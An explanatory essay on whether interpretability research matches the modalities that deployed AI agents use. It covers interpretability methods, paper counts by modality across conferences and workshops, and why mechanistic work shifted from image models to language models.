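# Does interpretability research match the modalities that deployed AI agents use?

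## What interpretability research studies and what agents take in and put out

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs. An automatic training process adjusts a modern model's billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, so researchers have to work out afterwards what those weights do. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability broadly, following Murdoch and co-authors (2019), as extracting the knowledge, mechanisms, features and relationships a model has learned, to explain how and why it produces its outputs. This definition covers work that only compares inputs with outputs, much of which is called "explainable AI". It also covers mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal activations and weights to find the computation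 behind its behaviour.

A modality is a kind of data that a model receives or produces, such as text, images, audio or robot motor commands. Companies sell AI systems that act on screenshots, phone calls or camera feeds, as well as text. If researchers mostly study one modality while the systems that make important decisions use another, their explanations may not cover the decisions people most need explained.

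### How words, pictures and sound become vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, partly by bringing in information from earlier positions (a step called "attention") and partly by transforming what is already there. Researchers call the vector at a given layer and position an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

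Images need an extra stage. In the most common design, as Lin and colleagues describe it, developers connect a vision encoder to an ordinary language model through a small bridge. The encoder typically cuts the picture into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector. The bridge, sometimes only a few layers deep, is trained on large sets of images paired with text to convert those vectors into a form the language model can use. The converted vectors, called image tokens, then join the text in one sequence and pass through the same layers. Information about an object stays fairly concentrated in the tokens from its part of the image. When Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, removed an object's tokens from LLaVA, a widely studied model of this type, its accuracy at identifying the object fell by over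 70%.

Digital audio is a series of air pressure measurements, thousands per second. An audio encoder usually cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures how strong each frequency is in each slice, and turns the results into vectors. These vectors can join the sequence as image patches do. Some models also generate sound directly. OpenAI says its gpt-realtime and gpt-audio models take in and produce both audio and text.

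Agents output words as tokens. A tool call is also text, in a fixed structure, that triggers a program to do something such as search a database. A click is usually a tool call with two numbers for the position on the screen. For robots, a vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs movements instead. Some of these models output tokens that represent small steps of each joint, while others pass their activations to a separate network that generates continuous values.

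### Four tools for explaining a model

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each piece of the input by how much it contributed to the output. If a model labels a photograph "dog", a simple version calculates how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the photograph accordingly. Bright patches over the snout and ears are reassuring, but one over the lead suggests that the model has learned to associate leads with dogs. The same method works on the words of a sentence.

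These maps are easy to make, but people can easily read too much into them. Lincroft and colleagues review earlier tests and report that saliency maps often look similar whether or not the model has learned anything, and that users attribute causal meaning to highlighted regions the model does not rely on. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish their work from methods like these, which offer little insight into a model's internals. A count of interpretability papers can therefore change a lot depending on whether it includes work on attribution maps.

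A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on many passages, some French and some not, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on new passages, the activations contain information about whether a passage is French. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review from early 2025, gives an example for models that handle pictures, in which a probe predicts how the objects are positioned in a picture of a cat sitting on a mat. The researcher must choose the property beforehand and collect labelled examples of it, which Lin and colleagues consider the method's main drawback. A successful probe also does not show whether the model uses the information, which could be present in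 every layer without affecting any output.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing that activation and observing the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the standard example. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the model handles landmarks.

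The choice of sentences determines what researchers can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the language of the prompt, because the landmark stays the same. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the part that selects which fact to recall. With images, researchers can add noise to the region that shows a cat, or edit the picture so that the cat becomes a dog. This takes more work than changing a word, because the two pictures should differ in only one respect.

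The result also depends on the direction in which activations are copied. Copying them from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. One component carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to produce "Prize". Corrupting either one stops the model from producing "Prize", but restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, so a researcher who ran only the restoring test would miss the component that carries "Nobel".

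In real models, disabling one component sometimes causes another to take over part of its function, which makes the first look less important than it was. Patching one site at a time also misses some effects that depend on several sites together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for an idealised case with simple connections. In that case, single-site patching cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of a class of possible interactions when two sites are involved, and 71.4% when five are. Patching is still better evidence of causation than a probe or an attribution map, but a negative result from it is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

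Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single neurons rarely stand for a single thing. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original. If h is the activation, f(h) the longer list and ĥ the rebuilt activation, training minimises

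‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₁

averaged over many inputs. The squared term penalises poor rebuilding. The term with λ penalises large or numerous non-zero entries, and a higher λ gives a sparser list. For the word "dog", the hope is that a handful of entries become active and that a person can name them: "animal", "pet", "has four legs". To find a name, people (or another language model) look at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly.

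Unlike a probe, this method does not require guessing beforehand what the model represents. However, the formula does not reward entries for making sense to humans. Rai and colleagues call evaluating these features an open research challenge.

### One click, from screenshot to button

An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, software interfaces or machinery, not only reply. Definitions vary, and many are narrower. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required the 30 systems it documented to have autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and generality. In practice, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. The index excludes tools that only write code, and its generality requirement would exclude a robot arm with one job, though both can act. The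 agents it includes update records in business software, edit files and run terminal commands, or click and type on web pages.

In an example from the documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The program that runs the model sends it a screenshot. The model responds with a sentence about opening the web browser to find a picture, then a `left_click` tool call with the coordinates [512, 742], then a request for a new screenshot. The program performs the click and returns the new image, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) used much the same loop, which the company divided into perception, reasoning and action.

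Modality matters at three places in this loop. The input is pixels and the user's words. The output is text, but it includes two numbers that can't be interpreted without the screenshot. The internal processing is harder to label because vectors from the screenshot and the words go through the same layers. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that the vision encoder's output aligns better with the language model's middle and late layers than with its early ones. If the model's representation of an image becomes similar to its representation of language about halfway through, a tool built for text may work well there and poorly in earlier layers.

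Several interpretability methods could help explain the click. An attribution map over the screenshot could show whether the browser icon or the advertisement beside it drove the choice. A probe could test whether the activations contain the icon's position. A researcher could patch in activations from a screenshot with the icon in another corner and check whether the click coordinates change to match. A sparse autoencoder might find a feature that is active on anything clickable. The sentence about opening the browser may also have influenced the click that followed. To test this, a researcher would intervene on the activations at those words, and the resulting paper might well look like language research even though the agent was working from a picture.

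### Why product labels mislead

A product's name doesn't reliably show its modality, since two browser agents could book the same flight, one using text and the other using screenshots. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lets a model work through screenshots and through a page's structure, including the accessibility tree (an outline of buttons, links and form fields that screen readers also use). OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes one method that uses screenshots and another in which the model writes short scripts that operate on the page's code.

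Voice agents are trickier still because developers can build them in three ways, according to OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide. A single model can interpret the audio, decide what to do and answer in speech. Developers can also chain a speech recogniser, a text agent and a speech synthesiser, so that the agent making the decisions receives only a transcript. In the newest arrangement, GPT-Live, a voice model keeps the conversation going while a separate backend, which can be a company's existing text workflow, does the reasoning and calls the tools. Callers would have trouble telling these designs apart, but each gives interpretability researchers a different system to study. In the chained design, research on text models applies directly to how the agent makes its decisions.

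In *What is Multimodality?*, Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021) define modality relative to the task, by the representation that goes directly into the learning system after any preprocessing. Under this definition, a chained voice agent's input is audio at the recogniser and text at the agent in the middle. The researchers reject definitions based on the human senses because a person takes in a text file and a screenshot of it with the same eyes, while a machine needs very different programming to extract the sentence from each. They also reject definitions based purely on encoding, which would make PNG and JPEG images separate modalities.

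The rule works well for inputs but gives an odd result for outputs, since Parcalabescu and colleagues also ignore whatever happens after the model produces its output. Under the rule, Claude's click counts as text, because the model emits text and another program moves the mouse. This describes the model correctly but leaves out the action on the computer. It is safer to record input and output separately, and to note the action as well.

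Tables of numbers are another modality. *Brainish* (2022), a paper on multimodal machine learning, groups them with images as inputs that have no time dimension. Lenders and insurers commonly base decisions, such as who gets a loan, on tables with a row for each applicant and columns for income, debts or past claims. Many of the models that make these decisions are not agents.

### Three meanings of "tracks"

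Whether interpretability research tracks the modalities that agents use depends on what "tracks" means. It can mean that research is proportional to use, so a modality with 40% of the use gets 40% of the research. It can mean that research follows changes in use, perhaps with a delay. Or it can mean that research effort goes where it would do the most good.

Different ways of judging whether research matches use can give different answers. In an invented example, screenshots make up 40% of what agents take in and 10% of interpretability research, and text makes up the rest of both. The shares are out of proportion. But if screenshots were 5% of use and 1% of research three years earlier, research has been following use, since its screenshot share grew tenfold while the share in use grew eightfold. And if most of what researchers learn from text also holds for screenshots, 10% might be about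 right, or even too much.

Each meaning also requires different evidence. Testing whether research is proportional to use requires two counts that sort modalities in the same way, and for the reasons above, published counts may not. Testing whether research follows use requires those counts over several years. Whether research does the most good is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what another study of images or speech would teach that existing work on text does not. It also depends on how much harm a bad decision does, which counts of use don't measure because they treat a misread X-ray and a misheard song request as one use each.

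## Counting interpretability research by modality

The available estimates of how interpretability research divides between modalities come from counting papers. This requires choosing conferences and years, searching for papers that might qualify, discarding those that mention interpretability only in passing, and labeling the rest by modality. It also requires a rule for labeling papers on models that handle more than one kind of data. Someone should relabel a sample by hand to see how often the labels are wrong.

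Each of these choices can change the result. A search for "interpretable" or "explainable", for example, misses work by the many researchers who study model internals but write about circuits, steering or features instead. At NEMI (2025), a mechanistic interpretability workshop in Boston, 11 of the 75 poster titles contain "interpretable" or "interpretability", and none contains "explainable". Searching abstracts would find more of the posters, but probably not all.

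A paper's modality code can refer to the data a model takes in, the data it produces, or the application the researchers had in mind. Someone might invent a general method for attribution maps and test it on photographs because photographs make good figures. That is a vision paper when coded by application, even if the method would work equally well on a table of loan applicants.

### Three machine learning conferences

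The most useful recent count comes from *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), whose main argument is that researchers have been inventing explanation methods faster than they have worked out what explanations are for. To support this, Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large machine learning conferences, for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable". They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the papers that primarily claimed to study the explainability of machine learning models. They then used Gemini to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 remaining papers, including three questions on modality.

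Computer vision applications appeared in 46% of the papers, language applications in 26%, and speech or audio applications in under 1%.

To check Gemini's coding, the researchers drew 25 paper-question pairs at random and answered each question by hand. Their answers matched Gemini's in 22 of 25 cases (88%). With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Only three of the 20 questions concern modality, so a random draw of 25 pairs would include about four on modality.

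How much could the errors matter? Suppose Gemini got 12% of answers wrong on every question, both for papers that deserved a yes and for papers that deserved a no. If t is the true share of papers that deserve a yes, the observed share would be

0.88t + 0.12(1 − t).

Solving for t gives true shares of about 44% for vision and 18% for language, so vision's lead would widen. The same formula gives a negative share for speech, however, so the errors can't be spread this evenly. Random mistakes are still unlikely to have put vision ahead, but a consistent mistake could have, for instance if Gemini tended to classify any demonstration on images as a vision application.

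The table below lists the appendix's results for each conference in date order, with paper counts calculated from the published fractions.

| Conference | Papers | Vision | Language | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 38 | 45% | 11% | 8% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 114 | 58% | 23% | 18% |
| ICLR 2024 | 92 | 38% | 32% | 20% |
| ICML 2024 | 81 | 47% | 32% | 17% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 126 | 44% | 23% | 23% |
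| ICLR 2025 | 163 | 44% | 34% | 30% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues describe the period as 2023 and 2024, but their six conferences include ICLR 2025 and omit ICLR 2023. Their headline percentages are unweighted averages across the six conferences, so the 38 papers from ICML 2023 count as much as the 163 from ICLR 2025. Weighting every paper equally changes the percentages little. The reported fractions are consistent with 282 vision papers, 170 language papers and 3 speech papers out of 614 (three fewer than the stated total), or 46%, 28% and 0.5%.

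Vision led language at all six conferences, by 35 percentage points at NeurIPS 2023 and by nine at ICLR 2025. These six data points are weak evidence that language is catching up, because the conferences differ in their practices and the year-to-year changes within each were inconsistent. At NeurIPS, vision fell by 14 points while language stayed flat. At ICML, language tripled, but from only four papers. At ICLR, both rose.

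The questions also leave out some modalities and tasks. The audio question asked only about speech recognition, so a paper on music, or on how a model detects anger in a voice, should have received a no. The phrase "speech or audio" in the main text is broader than what Gemini was asked. No question covered robots, tables or time series. At least 159 papers, about a quarter of the total, received a no on all three modality questions. Some may be pure theory and others may concern the kind of tabular model that lenders use, but the published figures don't separate them.

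The sample also covers more than "explaining a trained model." On average, half of the papers at each conference were primarily about models designed to be interpretable from the start, and only a quarter were primarily about explaining black-box models after training. If the papers on designing interpretable models are mostly about images, they could account for much of vision's lead. We can't tell, because the survey doesn't break modality down by type of paper.

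As a check, Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, and ACL 2025, a language one. They identified 79 related papers among the 2,871 accepted at CVPR and 108 among the 1,978 at ACL. Every CVPR paper had vision applications and none had language applications. At ACL, 77% had language applications and 12.5% had vision ones. Neither conference had any speech papers. These percentages may rest on fewer papers than the stated totals, because CVPR's fractions for most of the other questions fit a base of only 26 papers, and most of ACL's, including those on modality, fit 56. Whichever totals are right, the choice of conference determines whether interpretability research appears to be about images or text.

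### Where the vision-language papers go

Moshkovitz and colleagues told Gemini to classify vision-language models, which take images and text together, as performing computer vision tasks and not language tasks. A study of how LLaVA answers a written question about a photograph therefore counts only as vision research. The rule is easy to apply, but it determines in advance how to count one of the most important groups of papers for this comparison, since agents that work from screenshots run on vision-language models.

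The survey doesn't report how many of the 282 vision papers concern vision-language models. If v of them do, and none of those also received a yes on the language question, moving them to language leaves 282 − v vision papers and 170 + v language papers. The two counts are equal when v is 56, or about one in five of the vision papers. The next table shows the vision share followed by the language share under four rules, for two possible values of v.

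| Rule for vision-language papers | If there are 56 | If there are 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as vision | 46%, 28% | 46%, 28% |
| Count as language | 37%, 37% | 28%, 46% |
| Count once for each | 46%, 37% | 46%, 46% |
| Count half for each | 41%, 32% | 37%, 37% |

If there were 112 such papers, vision would lead or trail by 18 points depending only on the counting rule. It is hard to say whether the real number is near 112. At NEMI, six of the 11 posters on images were about vision-language models, but NEMI was a later and more specialised meeting.

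Counting a paper once for each modality seems the best choice if the question is what researchers have learned about, because a study of LLaVA can teach something about both vision and language. The shares then add up to more than 100%, which causes problems when dividing them by shares of use. Counting a two-modality paper as half a paper for each modality avoids this, but it assumes that the paper contributes half as much to each as a single-modality paper would. Researchers should apply the same rule to deployed systems, because counting a screenshot agent as language when measuring use and as vision when measuring research would create an artificial mismatch.

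All four rules count robotics research less accurately. Gemini would probably have coded a paper on a vision-language-action model as vision, and the results would not show that the paper was about movement.

### Two samples that lean towards language

In a systematic review of a different part of the literature, language was the most common modality, vision came second and programming code was the rarest. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed 55 peer-reviewed studies on explaining attention-based models, which they found by searching two databases of academic papers, Scopus and Web of Science, for work from January 2020 to January 2024. They recorded a modality whenever a study's input, its output or an intermediate representation relevant to the explanation belonged to it, so one study could count toward several modalities.

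This doesn't contradict the conference survey, because the review's entry rules favour language. A model had to be multimodal, generative or "multichannel" (processing several representations of the same source) to qualify. A text-only translation model qualifies because it generates text, but an ordinary image classifier outputs a label, so it doesn't qualify unless it is multichannel. Most multimodal models also include text, and the review counts each of those towards language. EMNLP, a language conference, contributed more studies than any other source.

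The review is better evidence about combinations of modalities. Vision-language and language-only tasks were among the most common, so before 2024 researchers were already explaining models that handle both vision and language. Its 55 studies over four years are too few to estimate precise shares.

Kibria and colleagues were more careful than most about using a language model to help with screening. They had a version of Llama 3.1 assess titles and abstracts, but made the final decisions themselves after reading the full texts. Of the 65 papers they followed through to that stage, the model's suggestion was wrong for nine. In seven of those cases, the model suggested including a paper that they rejected. If that pattern is common, a count that relies on a language model alone will tend to include too many papers.

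Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, analysed a much larger sample, but only of work on text. They retrieved 14,676 papers through Semantic Scholar, a research search engine, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to select those that dealt with language processing or text input and used, proposed or discussed an interpretability method. It kept 2,009. One of the researchers annotated 100 papers by hand. Of the papers Gemini had marked as relevant, 96% were relevant, and for each property it labelled, over 90% of its labels were correct. This is a far better check than 25 answers, although the 96% doesn't measure how many relevant papers Gemini discarded.

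The counts of 2,009 language papers and 617 papers on all modalities can't be compared to show that language dominates, because the searches differed in scope. Calderon and Reichart covered about a decade and many fields, including medicine and neuroscience, while the conference survey covered six meetings. An equally broad search for image papers might also return thousands. Calderon and Reichart say that their conclusions may not hold for vision and audio.

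Their sample does show how much the answer depends on which fields are counted. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models, 15% of those from the language processing field used mechanistic interpretability, compared with under 3% of those from other fields. Nearly half of the papers from other fields relied on the model's own plain-language explanations. A count of "interpretability" research may therefore combine work as different as a doctor asking a chatbot to justify its answer and a researcher patching its activations.

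### Mechanistic interpretability on its own

Research on model internals is a minority of the conference sample. Moshkovitz and colleagues classed an average of 19% of papers as primarily about mechanistic interpretability, and 30% at ICLR 2025. They classed 31% of papers as about concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders and overlaps with mechanistic interpretability.

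They didn't publish the modalities of the mechanistic papers separately. The best hint comes from their check on other conferences, where mechanistic work made up 27% of the ACL papers (about 15) and 8% of the CVPR papers (about two). This suggests that people who look inside models are more likely to work on text, which would fit with language researchers adopting these methods in larger numbers.

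A web search found no published count of mechanistic interpretability papers by modality for 2025 or 2026, so this section uses workshop programmes instead. NEMI's is a good choice because everything on it is at least nominally about mechanistic interpretability. The count goes by title alone. A poster counts as image work if its title names images, vision, a vision-language model or a known image model, and as language work if it names a language model or a language task such as translation.

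Eleven of the 75 posters, or 15%, are about images under this rule. Five are about models that only classify or generate images, and six are about vision-language models. Another 26 mention language. One is about music, two are about models of proteins, and none is about robots. The remaining 35 titles don't fit any of these groups, mostly because they mention no modality.

Those 35 make the language share very uncertain. It is 35% if none of them is about language and 81% if all of them are. The higher end is more likely, since people in this field often write "models" when they mean language models. "Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns", for example, is about models that reason in words, though you can't tell from the title. The image share is less uncertain, because people who work on images have more reason to mention them. Counting the six vision-language posters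 as language would cut the image share from 15% to 7%.

ICML's 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability listed 89 posters. By the same rule, 13 of them (15%) are about images, almost the same share as at NEMI. The workshop was broader than NEMI and included work on patient records and recommender systems. One title mentions speech and none mentions robots. Four posters appear in both programmes. Counting these only once gives a combined total of 160 posters, including one on music and one on speech.

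Only one NEMI title is about explaining an agent, and it concerns using a model's internals to estimate how confident a tool-using agent should be. Most of the language posters are relevant to agents, since many agents run on language models, but their titles are about topics such as factual recall, translation and arithmetic.

Two workshops are a small sample, and adding a third can change the shares. BlackboxNLP (2025), a workshop on interpreting language models, accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. If none of these is about images, combining them with NEMI's posters lowers the image share from 15% to under 9%. There has also been a workshop just for vision. On its Manifund funding page, *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, the organisers wrote that most interpretability research was shifting towards language models and "leaving a gap in our understanding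 of vision models". They were seeking funding, so they had a reason to stress the gap. The NEMI programme supports their claim for mechanistic work, but the conference survey found that vision was still ahead in the field as a whole in 2025.

Counting only the work at interpretability workshops also misses work that appears elsewhere. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, 2026) studies the internals of six vision-language-action models and identifies at least 82 concepts related to handling objects. It is plainly mechanistic interpretability of robot models, but it appeared at an ICLR workshop on multimodal intelligence. It also came out after every meeting in the conference survey. The absence of robots from the two 2025 programmes therefore doesn't show that nobody does interpretability research on them.

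### Papers are a poor measure of effort

A paper count gives a student's two-month project the same weight as several years of work by a company team, and it can miss the company team's work entirely. As an example of sparse autoencoders, Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2023 study of language models by Bricken and co-authors, which appeared in Anthropic's web series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. A search limited to conference papers wouldn't find it. They also cite a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong in which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and said it was giving them lower priority. Such a shift in a large team's effort may show up in paper counts late or not at all.

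The methods researchers publish on can differ a lot from the methods people use. Besides counting papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, mostly academics, who had used explanation methods. Attribution methods were the main subject of 18% of the papers, but 71% of the respondents had used them in a recent project. For mechanistic interpretability, the figures were 19% and 12%. The survey didn't ask about modality, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. Still, with a gap this wide for methods, there is no good reason to assume that the gap for modalities is small.

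Attendance is another rough measure. According to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025 attracted over 600 people. That turnout shows a lot of interest in model internals, but it can't be divided by modality, because someone who studies language models may attend out of curiosity about vision.

Open tools may be a better sign of where research is heading, because a good tool makes the next study easier. Along with the robot study, Grant released Action Atlas, which lets others explore what the six models represent. Prisma is an open-source toolkit for vision and video models. In a paper count, each of these adds one to its modality, as a single experiment would. Their effect could be much larger if other groups adopt them, so a better measure would count the later studies that use each tool.

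Staff time, computing and money would be better measures still, but none of the counts described here includes them. Including them could change the comparison greatly in either direction. One paper on interpreting a robot model may require a laboratory full of equipment, while a researcher with a laptop can publish several on a small language model, so paper counts could understate the effort going into robots. But if the biggest company teams work mainly on text and publish much of what they find on their own websites, the counts would understate the effort going into language.

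## Why interpretability research moved from images to text

Vision is the most common subject of explainability papers in the conference count, but language seems to be the most common at the workshops on model internals, partly for historical reasons. Mechanistic interpretability began with image networks. From 2021 most of its researchers turned to language models, while the older work on explaining image classifiers continued at the big conferences.

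How to address a mismatch depends on why researchers moved from images to text. Better software could help if they avoid images because the current software is poor, but it won't bring many of them back if they think language models are more dangerous.

### From edge detectors to language models

People began looking inside image networks almost as soon as the networks worked well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the image classifier AlexNet had learned. The network's early layers detected edges, and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns.

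Saliency maps then became the main way to explain image classifiers, and many researchers equated machine learning with image classifiers. At ICML 2020, over three times as many papers cited the vision conference CVPR as cited any of the main language conferences, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field and its vocabulary.

In a second approach, feature visualisation, researchers study what a single neuron responds to by repeatedly adjusting an image to make that neuron more active, then looking at the result. Chris Olah and co-authors published an influential study of the method in the online journal Distill in 2017. In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced how neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 connect to form small algorithms, which they called circuits.

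Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Images optimised to activate these neurons contained curves. When the researchers rotated a picture that activated one of them, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They set the weights of replacement neurons by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the replacements behaved much like the originals. They also described a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, the kind of mixture that sparse autoencoders later tried to separate.

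Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 to help start Anthropic. A year later, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the new group's first circuits in language models. The models were tiny, with at most two layers, and the researchers found "induction heads" in them. These are components that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

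Sparse autoencoders started a second wave of interpretability research. Bricken and co-authors reported promising results on a language model in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights.

Some interpretability researchers were working on text all along. By 2016 they had found neurons in earlier kinds of language model that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and BlackboxNLP held its first workshop in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that newcomers from vision and AI safety often reinvented this work. They also say that many established language researchers later adopted the word "mechanistic" for their own work, attracted by the newer community's energy and money. Some of the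 growth in mechanistic work on text therefore came from text researchers relabeling their work rather than from researchers switching from images.

### What the people who switched said

Elhage and colleagues wrote at the time that they chose language models because these models were coming into wide use and, being open-ended, could behave in unexpected and sometimes harmful ways. They also pointed out that the Distill project had tried to reverse engineer vision models, while no comparable project existed for language models. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah suggested that progress on language models might have more impact than some other directions.

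So both commercial use and safety are documented motives, at least for this group. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, eleven months after the Anthropic paper, so the group's commercial motive rested on where it expected AI to go. The success of language models as products better explains the many researchers who came afterwards. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many researchers changed fields as excitement grew about GPT-3 and its successors.

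Concerns about AI safety also brought in people who had never worked on images. Many of them came from outside language research or outside machine learning, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say that arguments about existential risk from language models often drew them in. These accounts refer to language models in general, although some people suggest the concern was about systems that reason.

Vision researchers gave a similar explanation. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised a workshop called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at CVPR in 2025, and knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a vision conference. On their Manifund page, they wrote that the shift to language was leaving a gap, and that the community interpreting vision models was smaller than the one interpreting language models. They believed this was because language processing has traditionally had closer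 ties to safety, an informed opinion for which they offered no data. Their case for vision in 2025 was also much like the one Elhage and colleagues made in 2021, when they argued that language was the neglected modality.

### Separate communities, mentors and money

In March 2024, Sonia Joseph introduced the Prisma toolkit for vision models in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024), written with the language model researcher Neel Nanda. Joseph spent that summer studying sparse autoencoders on vision models at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and then joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

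A second post, Joseph's *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (2024), reports that most people at FAIR were unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability, although the laboratory had been developing its own kind of interpretability for some time. It adds that the AI safety community tended to treat multimodal work as a simple extension of language work, and it calls that community's multimodal research "currently underdeveloped". These are one person's impressions, and Joseph openly opposed giving language models priority. A reader commented that audio seemed to be "largely ignored".

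Saphra and Wiegreffe describe publishing habits that make the separation plausible. Until mid-2023, the mechanistic community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops, so a vision researcher who followed only the CVPR proceedings would have missed nearly all of it.

Funders and mentors may have pushed people towards text. Saphra and Wiegreffe document that charities linked to effective altruism gave millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and that MATS became a main way in for newcomers from other fields. They also observe that the wider community often takes up topics from Anthropic, as it did with sparse autoencoders. Since Anthropic's group was working on language models, it probably influenced the choice of modality as well as method.

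The influence of funders on modality remains conjecture, because none of this establishes that they preferred text. They may have funded whatever applicants proposed, and Joseph's work on images came partly out of MATS. A fair test would compare accepted and rejected proposals by modality, or look at what students had planned to study before they met their mentors.

### Was text simply easier?

Text suits controlled experiments because a researcher can swap "Colosseum" for "Louvre" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. In the talk abstract *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman says that work on multimodal models lagged because researchers lacked good ways to corrupt images for causal tests. This plausibly explains why activation patching spread faster in text. It is a much weaker explanation of why the Distill group moved away from studying images, since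 the group had already found and tested circuits in image models by other means.

The group seems to have moved to models that were harder to interpret. In the 2021 interview, Olah explained that a vision model reuses the same detector at every position in the image, which leaves so few distinct neurons that his team had looked at every one in some models. The largest circuit they understood carefully had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Elhage and colleagues limited their toy models to attention partly because they had had much less success with the other main component of each layer, the MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

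One piece of evidence suggests that difficulty with images did push researchers toward text. In a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers describe trying to understand very small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They found this harder than expected and eventually switched to "just directly attacking language models". But the trouble may have had little to do with images. The networks had a hidden layer that nobody could make sense of, and the researchers contrasted them with InceptionV1, an image model that others had succeeded in understanding.

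Another suggested reason is that features in text are easier to name. Joseph describes an attempt to have GPT-4o label a neuron using heatmaps over the images that activated it most. The correct label was tree branches in the background, but GPT-4o named the faces and bodies of birds, a rabbit's face and a dog's body. A reader tried the same image and prompt with Claude 3.5, which mentioned branches and foliage, so this obstacle may already have been shrinking in 2024.

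Images also have a labelling advantage. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, represents both as vectors in the same space, so a researcher can often describe a part of its image encoder by finding the closest text, without writing new labels. In any case, researchers started using language models to label neurons only after 2021, so ease of labelling can't have caused the first move to text. It may have helped keep them working on text, although none of the participants quoted here gives it as a reason.

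### How one tool made the next text study cheaper

Path dependence means that early choices make some later choices easier, so a field can stay on a course after the original reasons for it have weakened. TransformerLens, an open-source library that Nanda first developed in 2022, is an example.

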